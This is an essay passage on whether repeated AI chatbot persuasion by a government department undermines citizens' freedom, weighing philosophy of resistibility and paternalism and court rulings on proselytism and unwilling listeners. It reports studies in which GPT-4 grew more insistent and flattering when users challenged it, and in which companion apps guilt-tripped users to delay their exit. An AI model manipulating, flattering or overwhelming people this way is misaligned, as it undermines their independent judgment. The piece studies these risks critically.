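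This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that learning from AI is irrational in itself. It works less well against the argument about warrant, which does not depend on AI being less reliable than people on average. A persuader that is usually accurate can be just as convincing when it is wrong. McKenna also sets aside people who use AI in bad faith, but the man with the weekly chatbot has to consider whether the department is acting in good faith.

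Suspicion might give people some protection. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), a study of debates with AI systems, found that people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. General suspicion is also a poor substitute for warrant, because it would lead the man to discount sound arguments along with unsound ones.

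He is better off with arguments that do not require him to trust the department. He would have to take its word for how followers of the religion voted, or look it up, but he can judge the comparison with pensioners himself, because he already knows that pensioners receive state money and that he would not take away their votes. If the comparison shows him that he has been inconsistent, it makes no difference who pointed it out or how many other people it has convinced.

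## When persistent argument becomes hard to resist

Most people can have one conversation with a persuasive AI system and keep their opinion. The man in the example must have another conversation every week until he agrees, and it is less clear that he could keep his opinion for a year. The critic's claim that the chatbot takes away his ability to avoid the state's argument, think about it alone and answer it (steps 2 and 3) depends on how hard these repeated conversations are to resist.

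### Influence that is easy to resist

Philosophers have mostly discussed resistibility in connection with nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice that make people more likely to pick one option. For example, a cafeteria may put the salad at eye level, or a driving licence form may register people as organ donors unless they tick a box. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, examine the principle that a nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist. They note that most philosophers hold the weaker view that there is a significant reason not to use a nudge that is hard to resist. The weaker view is more plausible, since few people would object to a fire alarm because it is hard to ignore.

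The most influential account of what makes resistance easy comes from Yashar Saghai, who measures it by effort. On his account, a person can easily resist pressure to do something if she meets three conditions:

1. She has the capacity to become aware of the pressure.
2. She has the capacity to hold back the inclination that it triggers.
3. Nothing in her situation makes either of these much harder.

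De Marco and Douglas reject the first condition. They imagine Jacob, an office worker who has avoided unhealthy food for years. His boss secretly tells the cafeteria to put unhealthy snacks at eye level, and Jacob looks past them and takes something healthier. He resists the nudge easily without knowing about it. Similarly, a man who never discusses politics with officials could ignore the department's chatbot without knowing how it picks its arguments.

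The third condition matters more here because persistence could affect it. A man who sees through a weak argument when he is rested may not do so after a night shift, and a chatbot that writes to him every week will sometimes reach him then.

In a reply to his critics, Saghai (2013) addresses Gerald Dworkin's objection that talk of an "ability to easily resist" blurs the difference between having a capacity and exercising it. The same difference limits what experiments can tell us about freedom. About half the opponents of a policy supported it after talking to an AI, but this doesn't show that they were unable to resist, and some of them probably could have if they had cared to.

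The effort account has a more serious problem when the influence is an argument. *Rational Persuasion, Effort and 'Easy Resistibility'*, accepted by *Analysis* in December 2025, argues that on this account even textbook cases of rational persuasion are not easy to resist. For example, a woman wants to believe that her train leaves at nine, and a friend shows her a timetable that lists it at half past eight. She could keep her belief only by deceiving herself, which takes some work. So if influence has to be easy to resist, her friend had a reason not to show her the timetable, and that reason was stronger because the evidence was good.

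A principle that persuasion must be easy to resist can't be right if it rules out good arguments just because they are convincing. But exempting good arguments altogether would leave people unprotected from someone who follows them home to keep arguing, as long as the arguments were good. It seems better to ask what exactly the principle requires to be easy.

### Avoiding, ending and remaining unconvinced

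A person can resist an argument by avoiding the conversation, ending it, or hearing the argument out and remaining unconvinced. These three ways match the abilities in step 2 fairly closely, because ending a conversation gives the person time to think alone, and answering back is one way of remaining unconvinced.

Freedom to reject an argument requires that, if the reasons do not convince the listener, nothing else about the exchange makes him give in, such as exhaustion, a wish to be left alone or a lack of time to think. It does not require that remaining unconvinced is always easy, or the friend with the timetable would be a threat to freedom.

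In a solo post on Oxford's practical ethics blog, De Marco distinguishes resisting an influence from resisting somebody's attempt to influence. In one of his examples, one restaurant owner lists calories on the menu to help people make informed choices, while another lists them to get people to order lighter meals. A customer who reads the numbers and orders the burger anyway has defeated the second owner's attempt but not the first's. Similarly, the man could accept everything the chatbot told him about taxes and still think that followers of the religion should not vote. The facts may be hard to disbelieve, but the conclusion is usually easier to reject. An argument that exposes an inconsistency in his own views, like the comparison with pensioners, makes the conclusion harder to reject, which is a merit of the argument.

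Being able to end a conversation matters much more than being able to avoid any single message. Brettschneider denies that citizens have a right never to hear the state's criticism, and nobody can avoid every monument and news report. Monuments don't require a reply, but a person who cannot leave a dialogue can make it stop only by agreeing.

A weekly chatbot with a working close button takes little effort to resist. Closing it takes a second, which adds up to about a minute a year. A user may find this irritating, but if irritation were enough to make influence impermissible, most advertisements would be impermissible too. After repeated refusals, though, the user may need a way to stop the conversations altogether. Someone who has closed the window ten times has presumably made up their mind about the conversations as well as the argument, and it is hard to see why they should have to refuse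 an eleventh time.

He has to work much harder if he stays and wants good reasons for refusing. Spending two minutes checking each of the AI's 37 or so claims would take him an hour and a quarter after every conversation, or roughly 64 hours a year. He could instead shrug, like Nozick's listener, and keep his old opinion with little effort. Brettschneider wants to protect citizens as people who can judge for themselves, so he ought to be bothered if most people can manage to refuse the chatbot only without properly considering its case.

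### Peter, Claire and the timing of reasons

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone good reasons can wrong her even if she could easily walk away. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, sets out Tsai's three conditions, which together are enough to make rational persuasion paternalistic:

1. The persuader is motivated by distrust of the other person's capacity to gather and weigh evidence independently in a way that is good for her.
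2. He conveys this distrust to her, directly or indirectly.
3. He intrudes on her deliberation, which prevents the independent engagement with reasons that she needs for the decision to be her own.

Tsai's main example is Peter, whose daughter Claire has offers from law schools and doctoral programmes in philosophy, and a month left to decide. Peter thinks she will overlook something and choose philosophy, so that same evening he gives her income statistics, placement data, labour market forecasts and testimonials about how each profession treats women. He makes it clear that he wants her to choose law, and he is not open to changing his mind.

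Everything Peter presents may be accurate and relevant, but Tsai objects to its timing and volume. If Peter had waited three weeks, Claire would have found many of these figures herself and decided which mattered to her, and he could then have mentioned anything she had missed. Because he presented so much before she had looked for herself, she is likely to spend the month responding to his case instead of putting together her own.

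Galley thinks the example of Peter and Claire depends on details that have little to do with rational persuasion. Everyone relies on other people for information, so it is normal to have some doubt about what a person would find on her own, and nobody would try to persuade her without it. Peter could have pointed out one article Claire had missed, hedged, and made it clear that the decision was hers. Most importantly for Galley, he could have been willing to hear her reasons for preferring philosophy. Galley says a persuader invites "subtle deference" when he expects someone to appreciate his reasons but leaves her no room to argue back.

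These replies show how a considerate father could avoid the problem, but they do not help the department much. The department sends more evidence than the man could check, and it will not change its conclusion whatever he says. He can argue back, in that he can type whatever he likes, but if his replies only help the software choose its next argument, this is not the openness Galley has in mind.

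Even so, the chatbot does not quite meet Tsai's conditions. The first is distrust of the person's judgment about his own good, but the department is acting for the people whose votes he wants to take away. Galley follows Seana Shiffrin in extending the idea of paternalism to other matters within a person's control, and counts forming moral judgments among them. In one of Shiffrin's examples, an audience member starts to ask a question, and a colleague who thinks she can put it better talks over him. Even if she cares only about the quality of the discussion, she has taken over something that was his to do.

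The third condition is also doubtful. Peter interrupted a decision that Claire was in the middle of making, while the man settled his opinion long ago and may not have thought about it since. A first conversation could prompt him to deliberate when he otherwise would not have, but the later ones resemble Peter's evening. Suppose the man finds the first argument troubling and wants to think about it for a month. A different argument arrives after a week, so he has to deal with that before he has finished with the first. If this continues, the department decides what he thinks about and when, although he still decides what to conclude.

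Human persuaders seldom keep this up, because it takes too much time and effort. A canvasser who argued with one man every week would give up dozens of evenings a year, and she would soon move on to someone easier to persuade. If she did persist, he could at least infer that the issue mattered to her, which he can't infer from the chatbot's persistence. Weekly 14-minute conversations with the chatbot would take about 12 hours of his year and no time from the department's officials, so he is the only one who can get tired.

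*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, another philosopher's response to Tsai, gives a simpler account of the wrong. It agrees that rational persuasion can be disrespectful, but holds that it is wrong when it goes against the person's will. This account fits the chatbot better because it does not require anyone to work out whether officials distrust the man or whether he was already deliberating. The chatbot wrongs him if it continues after he has asked it to stop, but probably does not if he enjoys and looks forward to the arguments.

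In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall explains why somebody might reasonably want an argument to stop, even if he can't answer it. Marshall assumes that people hold many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as keeping their friends. The man's friends may share his view of the religion, and he could lose them by changing it. If the chatbot ignores this, Marshall would consider it insensitive. If it raises the subject openly, it implies that his belief isn't based on the evidence, which is insulting. If it quietly works around his fear of losing his friends, it manipulates him.

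Marshall thinks political persuasion can be justified even when it is disrespectful, and that fully informed consent can remove the disrespect. His argument doesn't give the department a reason to leave the man's opinion alone, since the man's friendships are a poor reason for taking away someone else's vote. But it does suggest that refusing a conversation isn't always a failure of reasoning, even if the department might assume so after the tenth refusal.

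### What happens when people push back or say goodbye

Researchers have studied persistent AI in three settings, none of which closely resembles the department's plan.

Employees of the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that 244 consultants took part. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts from the conversations of 72 who tried to check the model's work. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, GPT-4 argued harder as the consultants challenged it. It first added statistics to support its original recommendation. If they kept pressing, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but did not change its conclusion. After further challenges, it appealed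 more widely to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes it flooding users with unrequested analysis that could overwhelm their judgment.

The result is more striking because nobody had told GPT-4 to persuade the consultants. It is also the best evidence for the claim in step 3 that being able to answer the chatbot may be worth little. Unlike a statue, GPT-4 replied when the consultants objected, but it replied with a longer version of the same case.

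Downes doubts that the business problem had a correct answer, points out that the model was old, and says that he too might defend his work if a professor challenged it. This is a fair objection, since defending an answer is often the right response to "are you sure?", and a model that gave up a sound recommendation whenever a user expressed doubt would not be helpful. Classifying the model's replies also shows only what it tried, not how often a consultant gave in because of it. The study does establish that a system can become more insistent when people resist, even if no official chose to make it do so.

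The second setting is closer to the department's timetable. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults talked to the same AI model about the same subject once a week for four weeks. The subjects were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation. Each conversation had ten turns, and the model had hidden instructions to keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the person change the subject. On-screen cards encouraged people to challenge the AI by demanding details, offering counterarguments or asking how certain it was.

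This design could have shown whether persuasion builds up from week to week, but it lacked a comparison group that had neutral conversations. The researchers also asked people to judge how much each conversation had changed their opinion, and people are not very good at this. If someone reported a change of 30 out of 100 four weeks in a row, we couldn't tell whether their opinion had shifted four times or they had reported the same shift four times.

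Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 (31%) completed all four conversations, and the average registrant started about two. Some of those who dropped out presumably had technical trouble or lost interest for reasons unrelated to AI. But all the registrants came from a survey panel and had agreed to take part, so a department that contacted people uninvited would probably have a lower completion rate.

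The third setting was apps that offer an AI friend or partner. Many earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so they have a commercial reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether users announce that they are leaving. Across three sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and the share passed 50% among some of the longest. An app can therefore often detect that someone is about to leave.

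The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user who chatted with one of six popular apps for four exchanges and said goodbye. They collected 1,200 farewells this way. In 37% of them, the app used one of six tactics to delay the exit. These included making the user feel guilty, hinting at something he would miss and describing the companion as physically holding him back. In one typical message, the app told the user that there was just one more thing to say before he left.

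In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased how much people did after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low baseline, since people normally do very little after saying goodbye. They stayed because they were curious about what the companion would say or angry that it was trying to keep them, not because they were enjoying themselves. The messages also made people more likely to want to quit the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the messages were needy or coercive.

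These experiments show that a single sentence from software, without any threat, can weaken a person's ability to end a conversation. A chatbot that answered "I have to go" with "before you do, there's one figure about your own street you should see" would be using the same method. But keeping people in a conversation doesn't necessarily convince them. Someone who stays because he is angry is probably not open to persuasion, and he may permanently stop using an app that relies on such tactics.

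### A hypothetical year of conversations

None of these studies shows whether the effects of repeated arguments accumulate. A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on the answer. It starts from the fall that Hackenburg and colleagues measured over ten months, from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points.

Suppose the effect fades exponentially, losing the same proportion of what is left each month. The effect after *t* months is then 12.9 × e^(−*kt*). For it to reach 1.9 after ten months, *k* must be about 0.19, so about 83% of the effect survives each month and its half-life is about 3.6 months. Now suppose the department holds one conversation a month.

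Under the first assumption, each monthly conversation returns the person to 12.9 percentage points above where he would otherwise have been, but no higher. The effect then falls to about 10.7 points before the next conversation.

Under the second assumption, each conversation adds a full 12.9 pp to what remains of the earlier conversations' effects. The total rises quickly at first and then levels off, because a larger total loses more each month. The limit is 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.826), or about 74 pp.

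| Just after conversation | If the effect only renews | If the effects add up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 pp | 12.9 pp |
| 3 | 12.9 pp | 32.3 pp |
| 6 | 12.9 pp | 50.6 pp |
| 12 | 12.9 pp | 66.6 pp |
| Eventually | 12.9 pp | 74.0 pp |

A man who starts at 20 on the 100-point scale would never get past 33 if each conversation only renewed the effect of the last. If the effects added up, he would cross the midpoint at the third conversation and reach about 87 within a year.

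The second assumption cannot be literally true, because with weekly conversations the same formula gives a limit of about 300 points on a 100-point scale. At some point, each conversation must add less than the one before. One would expect this anyway, since the chatbot presumably uses its best arguments early, and the people still opposed after several conversations are the hardest to convince.

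But the first assumption is no better supported. A second conversation could move the man further by answering an objection that the first one missed. Repetition might also slow the fading, just as revising for an exam helps people remember facts for longer. He could also grow bored or annoyed, and the effect could then shrink below 12.9 pp, which neither assumption allows for.

The exponential curve is doubtful too. It implies that 83% of the effect remains after one month, but Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments found that only 36% to 42% did. Those experiments used a different model and different issues, so the two sets of results may not belong on one curve. If they do, the effect drops steeply at first and then fades slowly. Even then, the shape of the curve matters less than whether the effects add up. If they don't, the overall effect would swing between about 5 and 13 pp.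 If they do, it would still eventually pass 60 pp, provided that the later fading stayed slow.

This matters for step 3 because the experiments so far support only the claim that people can resist a single conversation. If each conversation just renews the effect of the first, a hundred are about as easy to resist as one, and the department is spending money to keep people's views where the first conversation left them. If the effects add up even partly, the department could win over many committed opponents within a year, and it would be a weak defence to say that no single conversation overwhelmed anyone.

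Even a shift of 60 points would not show whether the man was free. A student who attends a year of good lectures on evolution may shift that far without losing her freedom to disagree. We would need to know whether the man shifted because he had heard more good reasons or because he was worn out. An experiment could help answer both questions by randomly assigning people to one, three or six conversations on the same issue, with neutral chats bringing everyone's total to six. It should let some people leave whenever they like and give others a strong incentive to stay. If those given the incentive shifted as much as the others during the study but returned to their earlier views much faster, that would suggest they had given in without being convinced.

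### Getting people to listen at all

The main reason to doubt that persistent AI is irresistible in practice is that an argument can persuade only people who hear it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran two experiments with 10,417 people and found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to either. Counting the expense of reaching people, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. But campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily, because people have to agree to a conversation but not to seeing an advertisement.

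These estimates date from April 2025, and newer models are more persuasive, but a better model does not get more people to start a conversation. The estimate that a department could win over 480,000 of a million opponents assumes that all of them talk to the chatbot. If only 5% complete a conversation, the number falls to 24,000, or 2.4% of those contacted. Doubling participation would help the department more than any plausible improvement in the chatbot's arguments. If the department wants several conversations with each person, it also has to account for people who drop out along the way.

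People also resent being approached in this way. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name a political issue that mattered to them, then described a campaign that disagreed with them about it and wanted to talk. The campaign would use either a human or an AI chatbot, and would aim either to inform or to persuade. Participants rated their reactions on seven-point scales.

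Using an AI lowered people's trust in the organisation by about half a point in each country and made them 0.4 to 0.5 points more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. It also made the outreach seem more of a threat to their freedom, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 points. An open intention to persuade raised that sense of threat more, by about 0.8 points, whether a person or an AI was talking.

Honesty probably requires the department to announce that its chatbot argues for one side, but then more citizens will feel that the chatbot threatens their freedom. Fewer will object if the department presents the conversation as information, but citizens will have been misled.

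Resentment may not keep people away, however, since the use of AI had no detectable effect on how willing they were to take part. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations reacted somewhat more favourably to AI than others did, perhaps because it is less embarrassing to disagree with a machine. The study asked about an imagined conversation with a campaign, so reactions to a real message from the government could differ. Still, the results are consistent with many people trying one conversation and then avoiding the next, which would undermine a plan that depends on repetition.

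Strong initial opinions give little further protection to citizens who do take part. In the comparison with expert humans, the AI's lead was 8.7 pp among people who were initially less favourable to a policy and 3.7 pp among those who were more favourable, although the second group also had less room to move. Knowing more about the issue reduced the lead only from 7.0 pp to 5.4 pp. People therefore seem to be protected mainly by avoiding or leaving the conversation, and much less by their ability to resist persuasion during it.

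A political party has to buy attention, but a government department could attach its chatbot to services that people need, which may reintroduce coercion. Citizens' limited attention protects them from the department's persuasion only while they can choose what to pay attention to.

### When the arguer is also the assistant

So far, the chatbot has been separate, and the man could ignore it. Suppose instead that the department supplies a general AI assistant, which he uses every day to fill in forms, look for work and understand hospital letters. The weekly argument arrives through the same assistant.

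The arguments may be just as good as before, but they are now much harder to avoid. The department no longer needs to attract him, since he opens the assistant for his own reasons. He loses little if he can turn off the political conversations and keep everything else. But if he can escape the argument only by giving up the assistant, he could lose hours each week and perhaps a job. On Saghai's account, the influence in that case is clearly not easy to resist. This case also avoids the timetable problem, because the difficulty comes from losing the help, not from the strength of the reasons.

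Timing also becomes more of a problem. A chatbot that writes on Tuesdays has no information about what the man is doing that day. An assistant may have a record that he has just asked about a polling station, or that he has been reading about the religion and is still undecided. It could give its reasons at that moment, as Peter did with Claire, and could do so every time.

He might also find it harder to remain unconvinced because, if he decides that the assistant gives him slanted figures about other people's taxes, he has some reason to doubt what it told him about his own. Most people would find it uncomfortable to distrust an assistant on one subject while depending on it for everything else, and believing it on every subject is the easier way to resolve that discomfort. Akbulut and colleagues found that an AI came to seem closer and more competent over five days of conversation, which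 suggests that the pressure to believe it could grow with use, although they did not test political persuasion.

The assistant could also influence him without starting an argument. If he asked it to summarise the news, it could put the department's preferred facts first, and he would have no argument to break off. Jacob's firm habit of eating well let him resist his employer's nudge without noticing it, but a man without a firm habit of reading the other side would have to notice the slant before he could correct for it.

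On the other hand, an assistant that worked for him could restore much of what the department's chatbot takes away. It could check 37 claims in a few minutes, identify facts the department had left out, and make the best case against the department's conclusion. It could also decline the weekly conversation on his behalf every time. Whether persistent argument is hard to resist may therefore come to depend less on how well the state's system argues than on whether the citizen has his own system that the state does not control.

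## How courts have judged one-to-one persuasion

In its wider wording, Brettschneider's means-based limit forbids the state from changing minds by any method that violates a fundamental right. Whether the department's chatbot breaks that rule depends on what rights people have against persuasion. Judges have partly answered that question in cases about missionaries, protesters and employers. In most of those cases, whether the listener could walk away mattered far more than how convincing the speaker was.

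### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights both guarantee freedom of "thought, conscience and religion". Lawyers call the inner sphere in which people form and hold their beliefs the *forum internum*. Under Article 9, a state may not limit this inner sphere for any purpose, but it may limit how people manifest a religion or belief if the limit is set out in law and is necessary for a purpose such as public safety or the rights of others.

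If this right covered the chatbot, the department could not argue that equal citizenship is important enough to justify a little interference, because the right has no exceptions. But the lack of exceptions also gives courts a reason to define the right narrowly, since states could not run schools if every deliberate influence on people's thoughts violated it.

Article 18(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of their choice. According to Shaheed's (2021) *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief*, the first UN attempt to set out in full what freedom of thought covers, the drafters reasoned that this did not apply to "moral or intellectual persuasion". The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, counts threats of violence or punishment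 as coercion, along with restrictions on access to education, medical care or employment. A government department that made such services depend on agreeing with its chatbot would therefore violate the Covenant.

Shaheed describes two other ways of altering thoughts that may violate the right, and neither requires a threat. One is to change a person's brain directly without consent, for instance by forcing drugs on him. The other is manipulation, which a growing number of legal scholars want the right to cover. Shaheed suggests four questions for deciding whether an influence is manipulative:

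- Did the person freely consent to it?
- Would a reasonable person be aware of it?
- Does the influencer use superior power to promote one narrative and exclude others, and can the recipient readily change or appeal this?
- Does it cause harm?

Commentators disagree about whether harm is necessary. Shaheed notes that influence that undermines rational decision-making may impair freedom of thought even if most people accept its goal as good. So the department could not rely on the merits of equal citizenship here either.

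The man never consented to the weekly chatbot, and the department is much more powerful than he is and argues for one side. All of this is also true of a government poster against smoking, which hardly anyone considers a violation of human rights. The chatbot differs from the poster mainly in how it uses its power. It selects the arguments it gives him by criteria he can't see, and he has nobody to appeal to if the selection is unfair.

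The department may have more difficulty with another part of the right: nobody can compel a person to reveal his thoughts. Unlike a poster, the chatbot works by getting the man to say what he thinks. He can refuse if the conversation is voluntary. But if his unemployment benefit depends on twenty minutes of real answers, the department is paying him to disclose his political opinions to the state, which seems worse than paying him to sit through a lecture.

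Some people also argue that states must create conditions in which citizens can think freely. A department might cite this duty as a reason to run the chatbot. Others raised the reasonable concern with Shaheed that governments could use such a duty to justify mass propaganda and re-education.

None of this is settled law. Shaheed's report does not bind any state, and he acknowledges that courts have said little about freedom of thought. The Human Rights Committee has usually decided complaints about freedom of thought under other rights. The European Court of Human Rights has also avoided the subject, but it has said more about persuasion in cases about religion.

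### A quarter of an hour in Sitia

Greek authorities arrested Minos Kokkinakis, a retired businessman and Jehovah's Witness, more than sixty times for proselytism, the crime of trying to convert people by certain means. In March 1986, he and his wife called on Georgia Kyriakaki at her home in Sitia, Crete. They said they brought good news, talked about pacifism and the politician Olof Palme, and read to her from a religious book. They stayed for ten or fifteen minutes, about as long as the median conversation in the experiments that compared AI with expert humans. Kyriakaki's husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, called the police.

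Greek law made it a crime to try to undermine someone's religious beliefs through inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of their "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". The appeal court in Crete convicted Kokkinakis partly because he had used skilful analysis of scripture on Mrs Kyriakaki, who did not know enough doctrine to challenge him. She testified that the visit was more of a monologue than a discussion, and that it had not influenced her beliefs. The critic's complaint about the chatbot is similar to the court's reasoning, since the man can reply but cannot match its knowledge.

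In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to three that Kokkinakis's conviction for proselytism violated Article 9. The court reasoned that freedom of religion includes the right to try to convince one's neighbour, because otherwise the freedom to change one's religion would probably remain "a dead letter". It accepted that a state could punish "improper proselytism" and gave examples from a report for the World Council of Churches: offering material or social advantages, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, and using violence or brainwashing. It declined to define the term further. The Greek courts had mostly repeated the wording of the law, and their findings did not show that Kokkinakis had used improper means.

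The Greek courts had found that he was skilful and that she could not answer him, so being outargued is evidently not enough to make persuasion improper. This judgment therefore offers little support to a critic whose only complaint is that the chatbot always has a better reply.

The judges disagreed about how far a state should protect listeners. Judge Martens agreed that Greece had violated Article 9 but thought his colleagues should have gone further. In his view, a state must assume that adults can decide for themselves, so it should not shield them from missionaries. He also doubted that anyone could say where "insistent and intensive teaching" turns into something like brainwashing. Judge Pettiti was willing to restrict coercion and manipulative techniques, but feared that an authoritarian state might abuse the power to assess which citizens were weak-minded.

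The dissenters were more worried about the listener. Judges Foighel and Loizou thought that some psychological techniques "amount in effect to coercion", and objected to entering a woman's home on a false pretext. Judge Valticos pointed to persistence, citing a Jehovah's Witness in another case who made weekly visits to spread her faith. He called this a systematic attempt at conversion and therefore an attack on other people's beliefs.

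By that standard, the weekly chatbot would also be an attack on the man's beliefs. But so would a neighbour who brought up the same subject every Sunday over lunch, and under Valticos's test it doesn't matter whether anyone minded. Judge De Meyer more usefully considered whether the listener had objected, noting that Mrs Kyriakaki had let the visitor in and that nothing showed she had ever asked him to leave.

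### The same message from an officer

Repeated conversations came before the court five years later. The European Court of Human Rights' *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998) concerned three air force officers who belonged to the Pentecostal Church and believed they had a duty to evangelise. Greek courts had convicted them under the law used against Kokkinakis, for trying to convert both airmen and civilians. The European court reached different conclusions about the two groups:

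| Listener | Relationship to the speaker | Conversations | Did the conviction violate Article 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Kyriakaki | Stranger | One | Yes |
| Airman Antoniadis | Lower rank | About 7, by his account | No |
| Airman Kokkalis | Lower rank | About 80, with two officers | No |
| Airman Kafkas | Lower rank | Number unknown; he said he started them | No |
| The Baïramis family and neighbours | Civilians | One sermon | Yes |
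| Mrs Zounara | Civilian | Several, over about five months | Yes |

Airman Kokkalis served in the officers' unit for about a year and a half and had roughly one of these conversations a week. He said the officers were good at their jobs and always polite, but that their approaches bothered him. Airman Antoniadis said he felt obliged to take part because they were his superiors. The European Court of Human Rights found no evidence of threats or inducements. It still held that Greece could punish the officers, because military rank makes it hard to rebuff a superior or withdraw from a conversation he has started. Civilians might regard the same conversation as an "innocuous exchange of ideas", but in the armed forces it could be harassment or an abuse of power. The judges added that the officers might not have applied pressure consciously.

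The officers' treatment of civilians was in some ways worse. Mrs Zounara's husband had joined the Pentecostal Church and their marriage was breaking down. By her account, the officers told her that she and her children were possessed by the devil, and she developed psychological problems. The court nevertheless held that Greece should not have convicted the officers for this. She had first approached them to understand her husband's behaviour, and she was eventually able to break off contact. The judges considered it decisive that the civilians were not under the same kind of pressure as the airmen.

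The relationship therefore mattered more than what the officers said or how much distress it caused. This is sensible up to a point, since listeners who can leave can protect themselves from almost anything a speaker says. But Mrs Zounara's departure after five months is weak evidence that nobody had put improper pressure on her before then, since the airmen also eventually got away from the officers when they left the unit.

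Airman Kafkas is the hardest case. He told the Greek appeal court that he himself had approached one of the officers to ask why the officer was so peaceful, and that nobody had pressured him to convert. But his father said the officers had exploited their rank and promised him leave if he visited their church. The Greek courts concluded that the officers had taken advantage of Kafkas. The European judges deferred to the Greek courts and decided that he "must have felt to a certain extent constrained". Two of the nine judges disagreed.

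Judges applying a law meant to protect people's independent judgment thus overruled a grown man's account of his own conversion. The department's critics could end up doing something similar. Suppose the chatbot convinces the man that his neighbours should keep the vote, and he says he changed his mind freely. To check this, a court would have to investigate his thoughts, which seems at odds with protecting freedom of thought. Examining how the department behaved would be easier and less insulting to him.

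### Mail, pickets and staff meetings

American law protects unwilling listeners mostly at home. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let people who had received advertisements they found sexually provocative stop the sender from mailing them again. The Court said that nobody has a right to press even "good" ideas on an unwilling recipient. The recipient's own opinion of the advertisement was final, so no official had to decide which mail was offensive.

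*Frisby v. Schultz* (1988) extended this protection to the street outside. Anti-abortion protesters had repeatedly picketed the home of a doctor in Brookfield, Wisconsin, and the town responded by banning residential picketing. The Court interpreted the ban as applying only to pickets focused on a particular home, and upheld it on that basis. The town could stop protesters from gathering outside one house, where the people inside had no good way to avoid them, but protesters could still march through the neighbourhood, knock on doors and send letters.

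The chatbot is just as focused on one person, but the man can close it, whereas the doctor could not make the picketers leave. *Rowan* is the better comparison because it concerned mail that recipients could throw away, and the Court did not think householders had to keep doing so. By the same reasoning, a law could let the man end the department's conversations for good without having to show that they were manipulative or hard to resist.

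Persuasion in the workplace has been harder to judge. Some American employers require staff to attend meetings where managers explain their views on politics or unions. California passed SB 399, which barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about the employer's political or religious opinions. The penalty was $500 per employee for each violation, and workers could also sue. The legislature feared that people might feel compelled to adopt their employer's views to keep their jobs.

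In October 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order that stops California from enforcing this law while business groups challenge it. Tallman (2026) wrote the opinion for a unanimous panel in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, California argued at the hearing that employers could still hold meetings and say what they liked, and that the law only stopped them from punishing people who refused to come. The judges replied that whether an employer had broken the law depended on what the meeting was about. A law that restricts speech by topic must meet the strictest constitutional test, and the panel thought this one would probably fail.

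California also argued that workers were a "captive audience". The panel answered that courts had used this idea only to uphold rules that apply regardless of what is said, or to let the government control its own property. Bruenig (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law*, gives advertising on public buses as an example of the second use. He also lists, among the cases cited, an earlier decision in which another appeals court likewise treated a Florida law restricting mandatory workplace meetings on certain topics as a restriction on speech.

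Federal labour law may offer workers some protection, but perhaps not for long. In 2024, the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that handles disputes about unions, ruled against Amazon's compulsory meetings on unionisation. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the board's now larger Republican majority has begun to reverse earlier precedents, starting with one on workers' outbursts. The ruling on compulsory meetings is an obvious candidate for reversal.

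American law protects people from letters they could throw away but not from meetings they could lose their jobs for missing, which may seem strange. On almost any philosopher's account, a worker who attends because her employer would otherwise fire her has been coerced into listening. The California law ran into trouble because employers also have free speech rights, and the law singled out their opinions on politics and religion. A law that let workers skip any meeting unrelated to their duties might do better because it would not single out particular topics.

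This obstacle largely disappears when the government is the speaker. The Ninth Circuit objected to content-based restrictions on private speech in private settings. A law that lets citizens refuse a government chatbot restricts no private speaker, so a legislature could probably protect them from the department more easily than from their employers. But *Rowan* and *Frisby* establish only that legislatures *may* protect unwilling listeners, so they do not give the man a constitutional right to make the department stop if no legislature has acted.

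### The chatbot under the same tests

The speaker's power over the listener best explains the European decisions. Because the department has more power over some people than others, the same chatbot could be acceptable for one person and improper for another. A retired teacher with a secure pension can ignore the department's messages, much as Mrs Kyriakaki could have sent her visitors away. An asylum seeker waiting for a decision from the same government is closer to the position of the airmen in *Larissis*, even if the department has promised that his answers won't affect the decision. Under that judgment, the department could not defend itself by showing that it meant no pressure or that it was as polite as airman Kokkalis's officers.

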